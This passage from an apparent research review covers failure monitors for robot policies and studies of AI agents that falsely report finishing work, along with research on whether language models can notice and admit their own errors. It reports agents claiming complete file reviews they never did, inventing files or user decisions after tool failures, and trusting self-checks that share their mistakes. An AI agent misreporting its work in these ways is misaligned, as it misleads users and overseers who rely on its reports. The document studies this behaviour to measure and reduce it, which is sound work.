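| Consistency over time (STAC) | 67 | 62 | 62 | 49 |
| Gu and colleagues' probe | 82 | 78 | 87 | 80 |
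| Park and colleagues' probe | 85 | 83 | 89 | 89 |

With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis distance became no better than guessing on new tasks, where unfamiliar inputs are normal and no longer indicate failure. The probes did better, probably because they had learned what failure looks like. Park and colleagues built the method in the last row. Results for some methods varied by ten points or more between test runs.

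On a real robot arm handling cubes, Gu and colleagues' probe scored 99 per cent on familiar tasks but 80 per cent on new ones, while the score of Park and colleagues' probe fell from 97 to 91 per cent.

Balanced accuracy does not show the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms, which matters to an operator. A score of 83 per cent could mean that a monitor catches 86 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of successes, or that it catches 71 per cent and raises false alarms on 5 per cent. As with rare faults, a smaller share of alarms are real when failures are rarer. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of successes, about 81 per cent of its alarms would be real for OpenVLA, which failed about half the time in these tests, but fewer than half would be real for π0, which succeeded 84 per cent of the time. A policy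 that fails less often therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate.

The warning can also come too late. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the STAC method, which compares 256 sampled plans with the previous batch, usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would already have finished. It needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. Park and colleagues' alarms came close to the start of the failure, as labeled by the AI model GPT-5.2. Gu and colleagues report that their probe can sometimes detect a failure before it happens, but in two of their real examples the alarm came after the arm had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

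### New conditions

Xu and colleagues tested their monitors under conditions that differed from those used for calibration. They trained the monitors only on successful attempts, because nobody can list all the ways a robot might fail. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through each attempt. In tests with a real two-armed robot, they crumpled the towel it had to fold and put a blue spatula beside the towel, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one.

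The best monitor in each setting had a balanced accuracy, averaged across settings, of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. These figures are optimistic because they depend on picking the best monitor after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose one beforehand. The tests on the real robot were also small, with at most 50 attempts per setting.

Thresholds set under the original conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved. On the real robot, most monitors got worse under the new conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt despite a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Recalibrating with successful attempts from the new conditions helped, but an operator can do this only after learning that the conditions have changed.

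Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a monitor for such changes in advance. They added distracting objects and reworded the instructions, ran the robot again and used the extra attempts to train and calibrate Gu and colleagues' probe. They then tested it with other changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The F1 score weights precision and recall equally:

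| F1 score | Every attempt called a failure | Original probe | Probe with extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With π0 on the real arm, even the improved probe scored worse than a rule that calls every attempt a failure. That rule is useless, and it scores well only because more than half the attempts failed. The figures average over nine threshold settings, some very strict, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. But the original probe had only 14 successful attempts for calibration in this setting, and a real operator may not have many more. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee, and that it may still fail under changes unlike those they prepared for.

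### Faults that the monitor shares

A monitor that learns from the same data as the network can learn to accept the network's mistakes. One of the networks in Guérin and colleagues' tests misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Monitors usually treat even these misclassified images as normal. One monitor draws a box around the features of each class and accepts anything inside, so a few misclassified images can make the box much larger. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors detected from 75 to 77 per cent on average, with almost no loss of precision. The small gain suggests that most missed errors have other causes.

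A monitor that reads the network's activations is limited by what the network extracts from its input. If the network extracts nothing from an image that distinguishes a glass door from an open doorway, a probe can't distinguish them either, however well it is trained. Monitors may also ignore information that is available. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

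If a network and its monitor share a camera, a fault in the camera can make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If the network is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those errors, the car acts on an undetected error 0.1 per cent of the time. If a dirty lens causes half the errors and makes the monitor miss all of them, the rate rises to 0.55 per cent. A test on clean images would not reveal this increase.

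If the camera freezes on an ordinary image, the Mahalanobis distance may stay small because the image is familiar, and successive plans may agree because they start from the same image. A progress check may eventually raise an alarm because nothing in the image changes, but the arm may have hit something by then.

A second network that reads the same camera would have the same dependence. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch, which could also make detection faster. For example, a force sensor in the gripper would detect the loss of weight when the robot dropped a cup, whatever the camera showed, but it could not detect whether the robot had picked up the right cup.

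## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Anyone in the room can see that a robot has dropped a cup, but when a language-model agent leaves a job unfinished, its final message is often the only account people read.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file reader, a command line or a booking system. Like any other controller, it runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next call. The calls correspond to a controller's commands, the results to its sensor readings, and the agent's final message to its status signal. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so this message is often their main source on what the agent changed. Other agents that continue the work in a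 new session also rely on it.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a customer asks an AI travel agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the agent's message is not a measurement of the end result.

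The software that runs an AI agent usually keeps a transcript of every tool call and result, so researchers can compare the agent's final message with the transcript. An agent overclaims when it reports work or success that the transcript contradicts. Researchers can identify this without guessing what the agent intended. A false report of success is not overclaiming if everything in the transcript suggests that the work succeeded.

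### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming on long but feasible tasks. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file reviews with planted defects:

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
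| Review of a computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A check that authorises only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect step |
| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job that reports success while failing |

The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and they did not break any tools or hide any files. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

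To measure which files an agent had read, the researchers searched the tool results for lines of text that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent or one of its subagents. Seeing the file's name was not enough. If any files were untouched, a language model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files.

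In 774 runs (67.9 per cent), the agent left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted the gap in 152. Its report was therefore misleading in 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs and 55 per cent of all runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report | Incomplete runs with an explicit false claim |
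|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 per cent | 59 per cent | 59 per cent |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 per cent | 65 per cent | 52 per cent |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 per cent | 67 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 per cent | 75 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 per cent | 76 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 per cent | 82 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 per cent | 83 per cent | 64 per cent |
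| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0 per cent | 85 per cent | 55 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 per cent | 85 per cent | 63 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 per cent | 90 per cent | 34 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 per cent | 95 per cent | 58 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 per cent | 96 per cent | 56 per cent |

Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims least often, but it usually failed to mention the work it had not done, and the researchers counted those omissions too.

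Some false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other claims were technically true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in one proof review. It said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named the largest group it had not read as the main gap.

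When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent when they touched every file. The unread material largely explains the difference. Agents reported 83 per cent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2 per cent when they had not. When agents admitted a gap, they missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

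The true rate of incomplete reading is higher than 67.9 per cent, because a file counts as read if the run read a single line of it. Only 19 per cent of runs read every unique line, and 18 per cent of the runs that read something from every file read less than half of the lines. Some false claims also go uncounted. One GPT-5.6-sol run reported that it had read all 240 proofs and counts as complete, although it read only 57 per cent of their lines.

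Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, judged the reports. When the researchers repeated the judging eight times, the verdicts were unanimous on 91 per cent of the incomplete runs, and the overall rate of misleading reports changed by less than a percentage point. Repetition would not reveal a consistent bias, but the judge's task was fairly narrow because it received the list of unread files.

A more serious limit is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The percentages come from long, tedious reviews, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent misreports a ten-minute job.

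### Work passed to subagents

Agents can split a long review among subagents. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the other half.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 87 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Planted defects reported | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
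| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 81 per cent | 94 per cent |

When the agent had to delegate to subagents, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But the reviews that were incomplete were more likely to come with a misleading report. Using subagents is therefore the better way to run a review, though anyone who already knows that a delegated review is incomplete should expect a misleading report.

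### Real coding sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and reported much lower headline figures. Some sessions came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. A language model checked each transcript for overselling, defined as messages from the agent that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. It found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions and 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own.

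Transluce rated behaviour as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. It then used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict. In one severe case, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions for the user. The agent made up a choice for each question and saved the list as the user's decisions. In a case that was not rated severe, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login that the agent could not get past.

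At any level of severity, the rate was 34.7 per cent in the public sessions and 5.7 per cent in Transluce's own. Most of the apparent conflict with OverclaimBench comes from what each figure counts:

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim or undisclosed gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4 per cent |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim or undisclosed gap | All reviews | 54.6 per cent |
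| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit false claim | All reviews | 35.9 per cent |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports from SWE-chat | 37.2 per cent |
| Transluce | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7 per cent |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8 per cent |

The three rates near 36 per cent agree partly by chance, because a false claim to have read 240 proofs differs from an unsupported remark somewhere in a long session. Smyth and colleagues also chose reviews that tempt an agent to stop early, whereas many real sessions involve small changes that the user can check at once. Transluce found omissions hard to detect, because its judge had to search a whole transcript for something that was not there. Most of the public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in OverclaimBench.

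The sixfold gap between the public sessions and Transluce's own is harder to explain. The users and the work differed, and experienced users may give clearer instructions or smaller tasks. An organisation that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

Yang and colleagues' figure is useful support for Transluce's because people, not a model, labelled the reports. They checked 435 reports, one per session, against the tool records. Both studies drew on the same public collection, so the support is not fully independent.

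They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, for example, said that its change would create the missing tables in a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code was throwing away every database command because each one began with a comment. Dealing with such a problem took the user 4.3 more messages and the agent 12.7 more minutes on average. These averages cover only cases that users caught, so they don't measure the effects of the ones that nobody noticed.

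### Comparing the claim with the end state

A transcript shows what an agent did, but not always whether it worked. Other researchers therefore compare the agent's claim with the final contents of a database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this comparison for 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which the correct final records were known. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. They claimed success in 36 per cent of these failures, or about 6 per cent of all conversations. They admitted failure or handed over to a person in 44 per cent of the failures, and the rest were unclear. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false claims, at 13 per cent of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest, at 79 per cent.

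Agents falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures on airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3 per cent. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, but only one setting allowed this, and telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

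Advani also analysed older models on tasks involving personal apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes. In 76 per cent of the failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". That figure excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, so their entries did not show whether the task had succeeded.

Microsoft's test suite ThinkingBox-Bench grades agents on 507 business tasks by checking the final records, including for unwanted changes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 58.3 per cent. Most failures followed a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and the agents sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues did not count false claims of success, but such claims matter when agents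 fail this often. For example, if an agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks and reports success on all of those and on half of its failures, a quarter of its success reports are false.

In that example, every admission of failure is true, and real agents come close to this pattern. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, all of which claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An operator can therefore usually believe an agent that reports failure and focus checks on agents that report success.

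Some researchers deliberately give agents impossible tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, irrelevant files or documents that did not exist. When the tool for reading a file was broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5 per cent of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5 per cent. Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they had failed to download. These rates probably overstate what a user would see today, because the tests used 2025 models and situations in which the only honest answer was to report a problem.

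Agents that control robots make false claims too. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex claimed to have completed the task at the end of 82 and 71 per cent of their failed attempts, respectively. Three agents in *CodeActionBench* (2026) did so in 15, 34 and 27 per cent of theirs. Those figures are probably low because some attempts ran out of budget before the agent could report whether it had succeeded.

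### Why agents make false reports

Some false reports begin with a tool that fails silently. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, after 10 to 25 per cent of tool failures. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions, naming a failure state the agent could report, cut the rate to about a tenth.

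That remedy does not seem to work everywhere. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study returned error messages, but many agents still did not pass them on. Changing the instructions helped only a little. In *RUIBench*, telling the agent which actions had failed reduced the share of failed attempts it claimed to have completed only from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. Clear error messages are easy to add and worth having, but they leave much of the problem unsolved.

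Missing evidence explains only some of these false claims. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model saw only the last camera images that each agent had already received, and it recognised the failure behind 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated surroundings that reported success after making no progress. The test could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or simply report success whenever they stop.

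#### A check that shares the mistake

An agent may check its work carefully and still be wrong, because it bases the check on the same misunderstanding as the work. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, a study for Turing, which sells AI training data, Park (2026) analysed 2,980 failures on difficult programming tasks. In 65 per cent of them, the agent ran its own checks, saw them pass and declared success. Agents ran checks in 76.4 per cent of successful attempts and 76.8 per cent of failed ones, so running checks was no evidence that the work was right.

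One agent had to write a program whose output did not depend on the order in which parallel tasks ran. It ran the program 100 times and got identical results, but it had assigned the work to the tasks the same way each time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, made a similar kind of error. In 11 of 36 steps, the model reported that all tests passed when its own tests had passed but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

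This is a common-cause failure, and the misunderstanding is the shared cause. The agent's record does show passing tests, so the failure is mostly not overclaiming, and teaching the agent to describe its record more honestly would not prevent it.

#### Lost context

A long job can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. The software must then drop or summarise earlier material, and the agent may lose track of what it has skipped.

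There is little evidence that forgetting caused the false claims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues chose collections that fit into the context window of every proprietary model they tested. The largest took up 76 per cent of the smallest window and the others at most 27 per cent, although the agent's own work also needs space. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Forgetting a few files could explain the false claims of agents that had read nearly everything, but probably not those of agents that had read so little.

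Agents also made mistakes when they had almost nothing to remember. The researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly and reported that it had checked every line. It may have reproduced the usual version of a familiar argument instead of checking the proof in the file.

#### Reports from subagents

An agent that delegates work relies mainly on its subagents' reports to track what they did. If a subagent skips some files but says it read them all, the main agent may repeat the claim in good faith. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document released with it) that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

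The delegation experiment fits this explanation. Among the Claude models' incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 65 per cent without subagents to 88 per cent with them. For the GPT models, the share was already 95 per cent without subagents, so delegation can't be the main cause for those models. The experiment did not trace individual false claims to subagents, and another possible explanation is that the gaps that remain after delegation are smaller and easier to overlook.

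#### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, training rewards both. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of complete work, 0.6 for an honest report of partial work and 0 for a false claim that it catches. If it catches a share q of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − q on average. A false claim therefore scores higher on average than an honest report of partial work if the grader catches fewer than 40 per cent of false claims.

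Graders used in practice sometimes catch no false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver some audio clips without permission, and the tool refused. One agent admitted that the delivery had failed, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the task, and both received the full reward because the grader checked only the final state. This kind of grading does not reward agents for reporting honestly.

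An AI grader that relies on an agent's report can miss false claims in it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent described a validation step that its code did not contain, and an AI grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service conversations. The best judge would rate a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Confident wording made the judges more likely to believe that a task was complete, whether or not it was. Those models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

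If this explanation is right, false claims should also be more common on hard or tedious work, where finishing takes far more effort than claiming to have finished. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports seeing such behaviour in Anthropic's models and thinks that long, difficult tasks make it more common and more visible. In Advani's results on personal apps, however, agents falsely claimed success in 88 per cent of failures on the easiest tasks and 70 per cent on the hardest.

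Smyth and colleagues offer a second version of the training explanation, which does not require the grader to accept any false reports. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, "do the work and say so" and "say that the work is done" earn the same reward. An agent that had learned only the second rule would make no false reports in training, but would start to misreport when it failed to finish a longer task.

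The most direct evidence on why agents make false claims comes from OpenAI, which reportedly attributed those of its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. They might have done even worse without that training, but nobody has published a comparison with a version of the same models trained without it.

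## Whether language models can notice and admit their own errors

Training a model to admit failure can help only with failures that the model is able to notice. A true report of an error therefore depends on two conditions. The model must have the information that something went wrong, and it must be disposed to state it. The two shares multiply:

share of errors admitted = share noticed × share of noticed errors that the model admits

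If a model notices 60 per cent of its errors and admits 95 per cent of those, its users hear about 57 per cent. Admitting every error it noticed would raise that to only 60 per cent. A model that did not notice an error looks the same to users as one that noticed and kept quiet, so researchers have to design tests that tell the two apart.

### Confidence and calibration

A model has some information about its errors if it is less confident when it is wrong. Engineers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. To measure this, they group the answers by confidence and average the gaps:

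calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to half its answers and gets 80 per cent of them right, and assigns 60 per cent confidence to the other half and gets 55 per cent right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5, or 7.5 percentage points.

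Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was almost perfectly calibrated on one multiple-choice test after its initial training on text, but clearly less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

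Good calibration is not enough for finding errors. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every answer 80 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong answers. Confidence helps only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's work

A model that leaves an error in its answer may not know better, or it may know better and not apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by showing a model the same error in two places. In one condition the error stood in the user's message. In the other, Tsui wrote it into the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. The content was identical, so a model that corrected only the user's error must have had the knowledge to correct its own. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction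 blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected as its own error) / (share corrected as the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that corrects 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 28 per cent of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent across 14 models with downloadable weights, on errors that ranged from simple wrong sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

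Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Much of the difference seems to come from what models see in training. Collections of example answers for ordinary assistants contain almost no cases of someone making a mistake and then correcting it, whereas the worked solutions used for reasoning models are full of them. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap without any training:

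| Model | Right final answers | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 per cent | 90 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Phi-4 | 33 per cent | 70 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 per cent | 79 per cent | 89 per cent |

Every one of these tests contained an error, so they do not show how often "Wait" would cause a false alarm, leading a model to abandon a right answer. A user who adds the word every time needs to know how common such false alarms are.

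The planted errors also probably exaggerate how much of the problem comes from models failing to use knowledge they have. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. The models could have caught those errors in their own work. They most likely missed the rest because they did not recognise them as errors.

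### Planting a known internal state

Researchers have also asked whether a model can report on its own internal workings, which they call introspection. The difficulty is that a plausible answer may be made up, and normally nobody knows what the true one is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this at Anthropic by planting a state and asking about it:

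1. Record the model's activations, the numbers that it calculates internally, as it responds to a request such as "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer of the network while the model reads the question and answers.
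5. Count a success only if the model reports an injection and names the right concept, and does the former before it has mentioned the word.

The last requirement matters because a model could otherwise notice that it keeps writing about bread and work out the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one in 100 trials. The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it produce garbled text. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, it denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

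A model that develops a fault in use gets no warning that someone may have tampered with it. When Lindsey left out that warning and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injected concept and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injected concept suggested that the model had noticed it, and such answers would be close to useless for detecting faults.

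### Detection without isolation

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large models with downloadable weights, using 821 concepts. The models often detected that something was odd but could rarely identify the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected.

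The injection also made Qwen more willing to agree to nonsense. At one setting where it was good at detecting injections, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real, but part of any such detection rate may come from an increased tendency to answer "yes" to any question.

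*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injections to a late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before its assistant training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it raised no false alarms but detected only about 10 per cent of injections.

| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
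|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20 per cent, and named correctly | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54 per cent | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32 per cent | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 11 per cent | 0 per cent |

The trials are too few to rule out a significant false-alarm rate. A model that raises no false alarms in 30 trials could still have a true rate of nearly 10 per cent, and one that raises none in 100 trials could have a rate of 3 per cent. Internal faults in a deployed model are presumably much rarer than that, so at either rate most alarms would be false. The detection rates for Qwen and Llama also leave out incoherent answers.

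The sharpest criticism is that the models may be detecting only that their state is unusual, not that someone altered their activations. The original design could not separate the two, because both were true on exactly the same trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect altered activations well, often reported them on these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

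Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies in general rather than monitoring themselves, though they do not claim that introspection is impossible. An alarm that goes off for either odd inputs or internal changes can still be useful, but an operator cannot tell from it which of the two to look for.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Smaller models often do worse, even when their activations contain the information they need. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal calculations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones 50.07 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had tuned the strength of the change, a simple probe reading the same activations detected it with 75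 and 95.8 per cent accuracy.

Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but it was less confident in that answer when Ferrara had altered the model. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs 64.7 per cent of the time. A model that Ferrara trained for the task classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, including changes in directions that it had not seen in training. So Qwen2.5-7B lacked a way to express its internal signal in words, and training could supply one.

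Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how well a model could identify changes to its own activations at different stages of training. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of the initial training, the model reached 89.6 per cent, but only when the change entered at the first layer. When the change entered six layers later, the model scored 37.7 per cent.

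The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. A planted change evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model could find it without broad insight into its own workings. A subtle mistake in reasoning may leave no such trace.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that separate parts of the network influence whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change. Blocking the parts that govern whether to report made the models answer "none" more often, even when information about the location was still available. The results depended heavily on wording. With ten positions to choose from, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 97 per cent of unaltered trials when letters labelled the positions in order, but in only 13 per cent when the labels were digits in random order. In *Latent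 Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document explaining introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, although the document had helped Qwen 32B.

An operator could avoid some of this fragility by reading the model's activations with a probe instead of asking the model. But all these experiments introduce an artificial disturbance, so they do not test whether a model notices that it has misread an instruction or skipped a file, which is what its user wants to know.

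### Reluctance to report

Language models fail to report some internal changes because of their training, not because they lack the information. Developers teach assistants to refuse certain requests, and many assistants also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how rare the faults are.

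Models may also describe their own conduct too favourably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models predict about their behaviour with what they do. When models were asked directly, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour, and they understated how often they would do harm. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement, which suggests that the models have some relevant knowledge but do not apply it to themselves. Among the questions that only described a situation, even the best reached a correlation of only 0.22.

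The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The first model apparently had some information that an outside observer lacked. But the review also cites a test by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

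### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train the disposition directly. Ordinary training gives an answer one combined reward for being correct, helpful, safe and well written, and a model can sometimes earn more by hiding a shortcut than by admitting it. OpenAI therefore trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output with a reward of its own:

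1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. A system message then asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed. It judges whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. It does not need to know in advance whether the answer broke any rule.
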